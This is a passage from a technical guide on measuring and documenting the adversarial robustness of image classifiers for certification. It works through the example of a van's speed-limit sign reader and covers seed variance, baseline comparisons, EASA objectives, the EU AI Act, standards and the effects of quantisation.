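Suppose the manufacturer attacks both networks on the same 1,000 signs, and counts a sign as correct only if the network withstands every attack:

| | New network correct | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline correct | 660 | 40 |
| Baseline wrong | 100 | 200 |

The new network gains 100 signs and loses 40. Its robust accuracy is 76%, compared with 70% for the baseline, so the net gain is 6 points. With b signs gained, c signs lost and n signs in total, the standard error of the gain is

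√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(140 − 3.6) / 1,000 = 1.17 points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 2.3 points, so the gain lies between roughly 3.7 and 8.3 points.

The calculation is precise because both networks were tested on the same signs, so the 860 signs on which they agree cancel out. If the manufacturer had tested the networks on two different sets of 1,000 signs and got the same accuracies, the margin would be 3.9 points.

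Another way to check the result is to look only at the 140 disagreements. If the networks were equally robust, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split as uneven as 100 to 40 would happen less than once in a million tries. The claim about this network therefore holds, at least for these attacks and for signs drawn in the same way.

The 40 lost signs need closer inspection than the 100 gained ones. If 25 of them are 30 km/h signs that the new network reads as 80, the van could be less safe despite the better average. To show how an average can mislead, Schweighofer and colleagues describe a scratch detector for metal parts, 80% of them blue and the rest red. The detector can reach 80% accuracy by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. They also list confirmation bias among the typical mistakes they find in audits, since developers tend to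 inspect the cases that went well.

### Repeating the comparison with other seeds

To test the technique, the manufacturer trains four more pairs of networks, using the same seed for both networks in a pair. Adversarial training uses extra random numbers for its attacks. These should come from a separate generator, because otherwise the two networks would soon be training on the photographs in different orders.

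Say that the five pairs, including the original one, give gains of 6, 1, 9, −2 and 5 points. The mean is 3.8 and the standard deviation is 4.3. The 95% interval is

3.8 ± 2.78 × 4.3/√5 = 3.8 ± 5.4, or about −1.6 to 9.2 points

The factor is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five pairs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

The interval includes zero, so the results don't support the claim about the technique, even though the delivered network is clearly better than its baseline. The technique may still help, since the results are also consistent with an average gain of nine points.

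The manufacturer needs more pairs. Testing on more signs would hardly help, because the choice of test signs explains at most about 7% of the variance between pairs, and the rest comes from training. If the true mean and standard deviation are 3.8 and 4.3, the manufacturer would need about 13 pairs for an 80% chance of getting an interval above zero. If an adversarial run takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, 13 pairs take as much compute as 130 ordinary runs.

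The manufacturer has to decide on the number of pairs beforehand. If it kept adding pairs until the interval excluded zero, even a useless technique would often seem to work.

Comparing single runs is much less reliable. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated comparisons using the variation they had measured in five ordinary learning tasks. Comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of the meaningful improvements and reported an improvement in about 10% of the cases without one. They recommend pairing the runs and requiring the new method to win at least 75% of the pairs, with enough runs to rule out a true rate of 50%. With 50 runs per method, this rule missed about 30% of meaningful improvements and had a false alarm rate of about 5%. In the manufacturer's experiment, the technique won four of five pairs (80%), but a technique with no effect would do at least that well 19% of the time.

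Seeds are also only one source of variation. In experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, the choice of data had a larger effect than the starting weights. Changing only the starting weights between runs, as researchers often do, was worth at most about two fully independent repeats of the whole experiment, regardless of the number of runs. The manufacturer should therefore draw a new split between training and validation signs for each pair, while keeping the test signs separate throughout.

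### How much proved robustness varies between seeds

The standard deviation of 4.3 points in this example is modest compared with what Le and Cao measured. Besides the ten digit classifiers, they trained ten networks to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, a dataset from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The design was the same, with only the seed differing and 100 test images per network:

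| Images | L∞ budget | Average share with a proof | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

As with the digits, clean accuracy on the Mars images hardly varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.198 points. The best and worst digit classifiers differed by 83 points in the share of images with a proof.

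Clean accuracy varied little partly because Le and Cao stopped each training run when its test accuracy reached a set level, 99.4% for digits and 84% for Mars. But it also varies little in other experiments. Le and Cao cite *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), in which the accuracy of 50 ImageNet networks had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

A more serious limit is that these were small networks with only ordinary training, tested on 100 images. Networks trained for provable robustness seem to vary far less. Mao and colleagues trained such networks with six methods, using three seeds for each, and the standard deviations in proved accuracy ranged from 0.03 to 0.68 points. With so few seeds, the true standard deviation behind the 0.68 could be about six times as large, but that would still be only about 4 points.

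This weakens Le and Cao's conclusion that the improvements reported in eleven papers are likely unconvincing. Those papers report improvements in proved robustness of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, and the seeds in Le and Cao's own experiment made a bigger difference. One of the eleven papers introduced SABR and reported improvements of up to 7.3 points. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, SABR's standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.62 points, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain an improvement of that size. Le and Cao are right that the papers should have reported the variation.

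Some robust training methods vary a lot between runs, however. On CIFAR-10, most of the methods Pan and Yao tested had standard deviations below one percentage point under AutoAttack. But one-step training with a random start averaged 43.1% with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. ELLE, a one-step method that tries to keep the loss close to a straight line around each image, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. ELLE's figures would fit two runs at about 47% and one that collapsed to about 3%. A developer can't assume that a method has a small spread just because a similar method had one.

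### Choosing the best seed

If results vary this much between seeds, a developer will want to train ten networks and deliver the best. *We need to talk about random seeds*, a 2022 paper on language processing, classifies this as a safe use of seeds, because the seed is a setting like any other and developers should optimise it on validation data.

Le and Cao disagree. They argue that choosing a seed after verification amounts to tuning on the results. They also doubt that a network has learned the structure of its task if a different seed can change its robustness so much. To test whether a seed's advantage carries over to other images, they split their 100 images into halves and checked whether the networks with the most proofs on one half also had the most on the other. For digits the correlation was at least 0.97, but for Mars it fell as low as 0.31. At that correlation, a network that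 is 9 points above average on one half should be only about 3 points above average on the other.

The Mars result is weaker than it looks because each half had only 50 images and there were only ten networks. With ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. A larger validation set would probably identify the better networks more reliably.

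Choosing the best seed seems legitimate for a delivered product if the developer chooses on validation signs and then tests the chosen network on new ones. Developers already choose when to stop adversarial training this way. A network that was merely lucky on the validation signs will do worse on the new ones. The doubt about what the network has learned is harder to dismiss, because a seed chosen for its resistance to stickers may be no better in fog. The manufacturer therefore has to test the chosen network on every row of the requirement.

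Picking the best network biases a comparison if the manufacturer does it for only one side. The best of ten networks is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so with a standard deviation of 3 points, it would beat a typical baseline by about 4.6 points even if the technique did nothing. The baseline therefore has to be the best of ten as well. To show how well the technique works in general, the manufacturer has to report all the pairs, because the best network is little evidence of that.

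### Comparisons that mislead

A weak baseline can make a new method appear to produce a gain when it doesn't. Mao and colleagues trained a five-layer network to recognise digits, using the code and settings from an earlier paper. Plain interval training reached 81.8% proved accuracy and the newer MTL-IBP reached 91.5%, an apparent gain of 9.7 points. With their own code and settings, plain interval training reached 92.9% and MTL-IBP 92.5%. Some of the problems they corrected in published code were errors in normalising values between layers, which readers could not have noticed from the papers.

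A weak baseline can also exaggerate the gain from a new adversarial training method. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, a one-step method called NuAT reached 50.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.3% for ordinary PGD training. But PGD training reached 50.5% when they used a running average of the weights, as they did for the fast methods. NuAT's advantage over that baseline is that it trains in less than half the time. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone could match virtually all the recent improvements on PGD training, including TRADES. An assessor should ask what simple measures the developer tried on the baseline.

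Testing with only the attack used in training, or a similar one, exaggerates the new network's gain because the baseline never trained against that attack. ELLE averaged 47.2% under a 50-step PGD attack, almost 15 points above its AutoAttack result. If one run did collapse, its PGD score was probably still around 37%, so a developer who relied on PGD would have thought the broken network was only somewhat weak. The final comparison should include at least one attack that neither network was trained against.

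Reusing the test data makes a false gain more likely. The speed-limit requirement contains nine limits. Suppose the technique has no effect, and the manufacturer compares the two networks on each of the nine figures, accepting a 5% risk of a false gain each time. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false gain is 1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. Here it would lower the permitted risk for each comparison to 0.56%. The number of tests should include those on any earlier versions of the network that the manufacturer tried on the same signs.

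Augmentation can also leak test data into training. If a developer makes foggy and rotated copies of every photograph and then splits the collection at random, copies of the same photograph end up in both the training set and the test set. Schweighofer and colleagues found similar mistakes in audits, such as putting images from one video sequence in both sets. The leak especially distorts a comparison when the baseline trains without the copies, because only the new network benefits. Suppose copies of 10% of the test signs leak into training, and the new network reads all of those signs correctly instead of 70% of them. Its score rises by 3 points, half of the 6-point gain in the example.

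The remedy is to split the collection by physical sign before making any copies. A developer who uses generated images also has to keep the test signs out of the image generator's training data. Pan and Yao exclude generated images from their benchmark, partly because very large numbers of them can blur the boundary between training and test data.

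## What certification schemes ask for and how to write the record

The van's manufacturer now has a target, a frozen network, test results and a comparison with a baseline. The assessor wasn't present for this work and has to judge it from the record. The record's required contents depend on the scheme, and several schemes are still drafts.

### EASA's objectives

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, has the most detailed list of objectives. It covers learned components that assist people or work alongside them, and suggests ways to meet the objectives. It applies only to networks that stay frozen in service, because EASA does not yet accept components that keep learning.

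The paper isn't law, and EASA says that it is not yet definitive guidance. But the agency can refer to it in a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how the project will handle a new issue. Applicants should therefore expect questions based on these objectives:

| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set the requirements for training, including metrics and acceptable levels for robustness and stability |
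| LM-05 | Document the result of training |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability across the whole ODD |
| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions |
| IMP-06 | Verify that converting the model for the product has not harmed its properties |
| CM-01 | Control the versions of data and other records |

Under LM-02, the applicant specifies pass levels, the learning algorithm, the loss function and its link to the performance metrics, the training hardware and software, how the starting weights are chosen, and the performance expected on each dataset. The disturbances used for the stability metrics should represent the ODD, so an applicant can't simply reuse the 8/255 perturbation limit from image research.

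LM-05 is easy to meet. EASA suggests keeping the training curves and the results on the validation data, and an applicant could keep both without mentioning failed runs or other seeds. LM-07 partly addresses this by requiring evidence that the training process is reproducible.

Under LM-11, EASA lists replaced data points, noise, labelling errors, random starting weights, optimisation methods and hyperparameter tuning as possible sources of instability. The paired runs with different seeds and data splits cover only some of these. A developer could also retrain with 1% of the labels deliberately wrong and report how much each figure in the requirement changes. EASA doesn't specify how many times to repeat the training or how much the results may vary, so the applicant has to propose and justify both.

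For a network that reads airport signs, sensor noise belongs under LM-12, while fog and snow belong under LM-13. LM-13 also covers inputs from outside the ODD, as well as adversarial test cases, which EASA defines as cases that do not come from the requirements. That definition fits badly when the requirement already lists stickers, because attack tests that use them then also count as requirements-based tests, which have their own objective, LM-10.

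Under LM-13, EASA suggests a simple form of robustness training in which a program searches for inputs that make the network fail, and the developer adds them to the dataset and retrains. This is weaker than full adversarial training, which generates new attacks throughout training. The added inputs also can't be used to test the retrained network. EASA warns that going back to an earlier step after testing may invalidate the test set, and the applicant may then need a new, independent one. Anyone who follows the suggestion should test the retrained network with new attacks on signs it has never seen.

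None of the LM objectives calls for a baseline. An applicant needs the comparison to claim credit for the training method, but not to show that the finished network meets its requirement. TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue is stricter and has developers assess the robustness that a defence adds.

CM-01 includes reproducibility, but EASA names only the datasets and the tools for transforming data. The applicant should also record the training code and the seeds, because nobody could repeat the training without them.

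### Aviation rules in preparation

EASA has started to turn this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, according to a paper EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

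A second proposal will connect this general framework to existing aviation regulations, as EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) said it was planned for 2026, but in September Ryan still described it as a future step.

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human present. Developers should write the issue number next to every objective they cite, in case the objectives change between issues.

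The industry standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, has also been delayed. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. At that time, SAE International (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The target is now the end of December 2026, and EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information and use cases in June 2027. The standard will be voluntary even after publication. Authorities usually accept such a standard as one way to comply, as they do with DO-178C for ordinary software.

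### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus were in force by 29 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU safety laws in section A of the Act's Annex I.

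Aircraft and road vehicles are in section B of that annex, so the Act applies to them indirectly. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules on AI must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements.

Article 15 uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine-learning research does. The term covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The same article puts attacks, including adversarial examples, under cybersecurity. If the Act applied to the van, evidence about fog and sensor noise would go under robustness and evidence about stickers under cybersecurity. The two files would need cross-references, because adversarial training against stickers can change performance in fog.

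Article 15 requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life, but it does not require robustness training. Providers can also achieve robustness with backups and fail-safe plans.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the development steps, the training techniques, the origin and selection of the data, the main design choices with their reasons, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements, such as losing clean accuracy to gain robustness. The provider also has to include the robustness metrics, the test procedures, and dated test reports signed by the people responsible. Annex IV doesn't mention seeds, discarded runs or baselines.

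### Standards and voluntary guidance

European standards will turn these general duties into procedures. If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU delayed the high-risk requirements partly so that companies would have the standards first.

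The robustness standard may still be late. Part 2 of the planned prEN 18229 series used to cover accuracy and robustness. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the Serbian standards institute's entry for that version, has a stage ending on 6 January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg, showed part 2 as covering transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German institute's entry, still has the old title, but its abstract is about transparency. On 4 August 2026, DIN opened new projects for part 4, on accuracy, and part 5, on robustness. The European committee has apparently split the old draft, so anyone who looks up prEN 18229-2 for robustness will find either an outdated text or one about transparency.

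DIN gives September 2025 as the start of its part 2 project and January 2027 as the date of the draft, sixteen months later. At the same pace, a draft of part 5 would appear in December 2027, when the first high-risk requirements begin to apply. This estimate is rough because part 2 changed subject during the project.

The cybersecurity standard is further ahead, so developers can consult a European draft on attacks sooner than one on conditions such as fog. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is the May 2026 draft of that standard, prEN 18282, which the European standards bodies sent to their members for comment. Portail Qualité still listed the standard as under development in July.

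The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess neural networks, not how to train them. Part 1, which CEN-CENELEC adopted in Europe as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), is an overview of existing methods. Part 2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. Part 3, which is still a draft, covers statistical methods and defines stability as the ability to produce an unchanged output under specified changes to the input. EASA's definition allows small changes in the output and also covers changes in the training data, so a record that mentions stability has to cite the definition it uses.

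Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a non-binding robustness guideline to help providers interpret Article 15. It came out of the country's regulatory sandbox, where companies and officials try out compliance together. Following the guideline gives no presumption of conformity. The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS has a voluntary assessment catalogue that treats robustness as part of reliability. Developers who use it analyse the risk, set measurable criteria, and document their measures for the data, the model, the surrounding system and its operation. They then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

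The main texts compare as follows in December 2026:

| Text | Status | Does it cover training itself? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, not yet applicable | No, it sets the result to achieve |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Binding, not yet applicable | Yes: techniques, data, design choices and trade-offs |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance for individual projects | Yes: settings, curves, reproducibility and stability |
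| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Yes, as part of AI assurance |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Yes, it is a process standard |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Voluntary; part 3 is a draft | No, it covers assessment |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Voluntary | Yes, among the measures for the model |

### What goes into the record

A developer can write one record for all of these schemes and add an index for each assessor. The record needs nine kinds of information, two of which hardly any scheme requires:

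| Content | Main provisions that call for it |
|---|---|
| Target and the reason for it | LM-02, Annex IV |
| Training method and settings | LM-02, Annex IV |
| Versions of data and code | CM-01, Annex IV |
| Seeds and the spread between runs | LM-07, LM-11 |
| Training curves | LM-05 |
| Discarded runs | None explicitly |
| Baseline comparison | TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue |
| Attack and test settings | LM-13, Annex IV |
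| Remaining failures | LM-09, Annex IV |

A good result means less if it is the best of many attempts, so the record should include discarded runs. The training software should log every run automatically when it starts, with its seed and settings, because a log that engineers fill in afterward tends to leave out runs that failed. The developer then adds the reason for abandoning each discarded run. The reason matters because a collapse in robust accuracy, unlike a disk failure, is evidence about the method, and leaving it out would make the training look more stable than it is.

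The record should give a dated reason for the target that cites the hazard analysis or the ODD, so that the assessor can check that the target was set before the results came in. The developer also needs a fixed copy or a digital fingerprint of each dataset, because the contents of a folder called "latest" may have changed by the time of the audit. Attack settings have to include the number of steps and starting points as well as the attack's name, because "robust to PGD" could refer to an attack with seven steps or five hundred.

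A simple test of the record is to have an engineer from another team retrain the network from it. Different hardware and rounding may produce different weights, but the new network's scores should fall within the recorded spread. If they don't, the record is probably missing something that matters.

### A completed entry

This entry covers the sticker row of the speed-limit requirement. All of its dates, settings and results are invented.

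| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | In clear air, with an attacker choosing any patch up to 5% of the sign's face that leaves the number readable: at least 85% of signs correct, at most 5% read as a higher limit. Date: 2 March, before training |
| Reason | Security analysis: a sticker of this size could go unnoticed for weeks. The system only warns the driver |
| Method | Adversarial training: random patch position, then 10 PGD steps on the pixels inside the patch |
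| Data and code | Photograph collection 7, split by physical sign; code version 212; fixed library versions; one model of graphics processor |
| Seeds | 101 to 105, with 101 named in advance as the delivered network |
| Tuning | 12 trials each for the new network and the baseline, on validation signs |
| Curves | Accuracy on attacked validation signs peaked at pass 62 of 90; final weights from pass 62 |
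| Discarded runs | Two: a disk failure, and a trial with 10% patches that cut clear-air accuracy to 93% |
| Test attack | 100 patch positions, 5 starts at each, 500 PGD steps, plus a search without gradients. Cutting the steps to 50 raised accuracy by only 0.3 points |
| Result | 880 of 1,000 unseen signs correct; 31 read as a higher limit |
| Readability check | The network first failed on 139 signs. Three reviewers could not read the number on 19 of them, and further attacks on those 19 found no readable patch that worked |
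| Baseline | 520 signs correct. Gain: 36.0 points, 95% interval 32.8 to 39.2. Mean gain over five pairs: 33.6 points, interval 29.1 to 38.1 |
| Effect on other rows | Clear air: 96.9% (baseline 98.0%). Fog: 87.9% (baseline 89.4%) |
| 8-bit version in the van | 871 signs correct with stickers; 34 read as a higher limit; 96.7% correct in clear air |
| Remaining failures | 22 of the 110 signs for 30 km/h read as 80. No tests of stickers in fog |

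An assessor should start with the readability check, because the result depends on how three reviewers judged 19 images. Showing 85% accuracy with 95% confidence on 1,000 signs allows at most 131 errors. The network passes with 120, but would have failed with the original 139. The manufacturer should keep the 19 images and the reviewers' instructions for the assessor. The reviewers should not have known which answers would help the network pass.

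The last row is more worrying than the headline result. The network reads only 3.1% of all stickered signs as a higher limit, which meets the requirement, but an attacker can make it read one in five 30 signs as an 80. The two required percentages alone would not have shown this. LM-09 has applicants pass their final test results back to the safety assessment, and a figure like this is a good reason to do so. The safety engineers might add a separate limit for this error, or have the van check the reading against a map.

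The baseline row supports both claims from the comparison of networks, that this network is more robust than its baseline and that the technique raised robustness in repeated training. The other rows show that the technique lowered accuracy by 1.1 points in clear air and 1.5 in fog. The manufacturer can reuse the same sentence for the trade-offs in Annex IV.

### After quantisation, conversion or retraining

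The 8-bit version needs its own row because it is a different network. Quantisation rounds weights, and often the values between layers, to a small set of levels so that the network runs on a cheaper computer. The rounding can remove robustness while clean accuracy hardly changes.

The two-input classifier from the section on adversarial training shows how. After two adversarial steps, its weights were (2.047, −0.942) and its bias was −0.395. The worst change within the budget moved the input from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.45, 0.55), where the score was 0.009, just enough for the right answer. Rounding every number to the nearest eighth gives weights (2, −1) and a bias of −0.375. The scores become

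original input: 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.375 = 0.425

attacked input: 2 × 0.45 − 0.55 − 0.375 = −0.025

The classifier still gets the original input right, but the attack now succeeds. A test on undisturbed inputs would have missed the difference.

Quantisation can also make a network look more robust than it is, because rounding masks the gradient that an ordinary PGD attack follows. The developer has to use an attack that ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient, and should also test the quantised network with the attacks that succeeded on the original.

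EASA separates two kinds of change after training. If an optimisation such as pruning (removing weights) or quantisation may affect the model's behaviour, the applicant documents and assesses it under LM-06 and verifies the changed model as part of the learning process. Changes that leave behaviour intact belong to implementation, where the applicant sets a tolerance for differences between the outputs of the trained and final models and shows under IMP-06 that the required properties still hold. EASA expects applicants to need specific methods, such as formal methods, to show this.

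The applicant then tests performance, stability and robustness again on the final model, under IMP-08 to IMP-10. EASA's suggested cases for IMP-10 include weather and inputs from outside the ODD. They don't include adversarial cases, although those for LM-13 do. An applicant whose requirement includes attacks should repeat the attacks on the final model, because that is the model an attacker will face.

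In the next table, the rows on a new airport, new training software and a new computer follow EASA's own list of changes. The rest apply the same reasoning to other cases:

| Change | What to repeat | What to reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to another file format | Output comparison, test set, hardest attacks | Training records, baseline comparison |
| Quantisation or pruning | All robustness tests and any proofs | Training records |
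| New computer in the product | Implementation and final-model tests | Training records, trained-model tests |
| Same function at a new airport | Data for the changed ODD, training results, all tests | Architecture |
| New version of the training software | Training and its records, all tests | Datasets |
| Retraining on new photographs | All tests and proofs on the new weights | The target, and the five-pair comparison if the recipe is unchanged |

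For a new airport, EASA expects no change under LM-02, the objective that contains the robustness metrics and their levels. That seems too lenient, because if the new airport has thicker fog, the strength of the disturbances has to change with the ODD, and the applicant should revisit the target before looking at any results.

The distinction between a network and a technique matters when the manufacturer retrains. The manufacturer's five pairs suggest that adversarial training will help again next year if the method, architecture and kind of data stay the same. But the manufacturer still has to repeat the sticker tests from the beginning, because the pairs do not show that next year's network meets the requirement.

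The manufacturer can test the 8-bit version on the same 1,000 signs if it makes no choice based on the result. If that version fails and the engineers try other ways of rounding until one passes, those signs have become validation data, and the manufacturer needs new test signs. This is a real risk in the example, because the 8-bit version made 129 errors and the limit is 131.

A company that buys a finished model can't repeat the training. EASA lets the applicant take credit from the supplier's documentation for objectives such as LM-05 and LM-11. If the documentation is insufficient, the applicant has to meet those objectives itself, which may be impossible without the supplier's data and code. Buyers should therefore ask for the training record before signing. If they fine-tune a purchased model on their own data, all the LM objectives up to LM-15 apply.

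The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. For systems that keep learning in service, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

### From the record to an assurance argument

A complete record can still be hard to judge if it only lists results, without showing which claim each one supports. AMLAS, the assurance guidance from the University of York, addresses this with a structured argument. It divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developer collects evidence and fills in a template that connects it to a claim.

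For the sticker entry, the top claim might be that the sign reader meets its sticker requirement in clear air when running in the van. It depends on five narrower claims:

1. The requirement is adequate. The evidence is the hazard analysis, the security analysis and the dated target.
2. The data suit the requirement. The evidence is the description of the collection, the split by physical sign and the check that the test signs cover every speed limit.
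3. The training method is appropriate. The evidence is the log of settings, curves and discarded runs, with the baseline comparison as the reason for choosing adversarial training.
4. The trained network meets the requirement. The evidence is the result on unseen signs, the attack settings and the readability check.
5. The version in the van meets it too. The evidence is the repeated test of the 8-bit network on the van's own computer.

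AMLAS keeps the verification data away from the development team, so claim 4 does not rest on signs that the engineers could have tuned for. Its model development log is also a good place to record discarded runs, which the regulatory texts don't mention.

Laying out the argument like this shows what happens when a piece of evidence fails. If the assessor finds that the baseline was badly tuned, claim 3 becomes weaker, but the test results behind claims 4 and 5 don't change. If the assessor rejects the readability check, the network no longer passes, however well the developer ran the training. The 22 signs for 30 that the network classified as 80 count against claim 1, because the requirement it met was too loose for the most dangerous error.

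## How much the evidence can support in a certification decision

The record for the van's sign reader shows that adversarial training made it more robust and that it meets its written requirement. The assessor still has to decide whether the van is acceptably safe with the sign reader in it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that claims and evidence give only the appearance of assurance unless a sound argument connects them.

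### Disturbances that were not in the training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each against one kind of attack, and tested them against others. Six of the attacks served as unforeseen ones: L1 changes, warping, changes to the compressed image data, and artificial fog, snow and texture that an attacker had optimised. A score of 100 means that a network did as well as the best networks trained on that very attack. These are the results for L∞ training, with budgets in steps out of 255:

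| Training | Clean accuracy | Score on L∞ attacks | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some robustness carried over, since every trained network beat the ordinary one on the unforeseen attacks. But raising the budget from 4 to 32 improved the score on the trained L∞ attack by 16 points and lowered it on the others by more than 10, so an assessor who saw only the L∞ scores would prefer the network that is weaker against unforeseen attacks.

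The largest study of this question is by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*. They tested 706 robust networks on images that differed from the training data, and with attacks that differed from the training attack. For CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255, robust accuracy fell by 18 points on average in both cases. Their results include the highest-ranked network at the time and the one-step method of Wong and colleagues:

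| Network | Usual test | Trained attack on shifted images | Unforeseen attacks on usual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| One-step training | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% |
| Advantage | 27.4 points | 19.1 points | 11.0 points |

About 70% of the advantage remained when the images changed, but only 40% remained when the attack changed. Averages also hide some very large losses. Under Gaussian noise, robust accuracy fell by 9 points on average but by 46 points for one method.

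The average loss was 30 points for attacks on images that were already foggy, a combination the van's manufacturer didn't test. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports a similar problem with adversarial patches. Robust accuracy fell sharply across ten ImageNet classifiers when natural noise was also present.

Other studies, however, have found that robustness can extend beyond the conditions used in training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 240 ways of adapting a pretrained network with adversarial training, on six small datasets. On two of these datasets, the best network stayed above 80% accuracy on clean images, on attacks under three different norms and on common corruptions, although training used only L∞ attacks. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, found that both tested and proved robustness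 carried over to kinds of images absent from training. Visual similarity to the training images was a poor predictor of how well robustness carried over, so an assessor can't rely on it to predict this.

These results are more compatible than they seem. Li and colleagues also found that networks with higher robust accuracy in the usual test mostly had higher robust accuracy after a shift. This trend helps a developer choose between networks, but the better network may still not be good enough. Li and colleagues predicted from the same trend that existing methods could reach at most 43% robust accuracy on shifted ImageNet images. The trend may also be weaker for the small networks that fit on a vehicle's computer. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the average absolute rank correlation between results on different disturbances was 0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones.

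Training a model on every disturbance at once does not reliably make it robust to all of them. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that, in a simple statistical setting, gaining robustness to one type of change must reduce robustness to another. The paper also reports that a digit classifier trained against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together reached only 50% robust accuracy, partly because of gradient masking.

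It is also hard to predict whether training against one disturbance will improve robustness to another. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against adversarial warping transferred poorly to other attacks and sometimes reduced robustness to them. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020), adding warped images to the training data improved robustness to every unseen disturbance tested except Gaussian noise.

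*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that one network's advantage over another may disappear when the same kind of shift gets only slightly stronger. The van's manufacturer should therefore test at a visibility of 180 metres as well as 200, even though the requirement stops at 200 metres. Drivers don't measure the fog before setting off, so they could drive in fog slightly thicker than the limit, where performance could drop sharply.

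Some real-world changes don't resemble any of these disturbances. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected images that differed in artistic style, blur, camera and location. Larger models and data augmentation helped with changes in texture and fine detail, but not with changes in geography, and no method they tested helped consistently. If the manufacturer starts selling the van in a country with different signs, its evidence about stickers and fog will be of little use there.

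Robustness training also doesn't make a network classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks disagreed, and had 60 people choose between the two answers. Exactly one of the two networks matches each choice, so the average has to be 50%, and each of the four networks involved was close to that. The results for 17 other robust networks are more informative. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a robust sign reader will fail only on signs that would puzzle a driver.

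### Guarantees near test inputs and across the operating domain

According to Vidot and colleagues' summary, the EU requires aircraft systems to perform their intended function safely under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. A proof for one photograph covers only the images within the budget around it. At a budget of 1/255, it doesn't even cover a second photograph of the same sign from the same place. The van's sensor noise of 0.035 is about nine steps out of 255, so many pixels in the second photograph will differ by more than one step.

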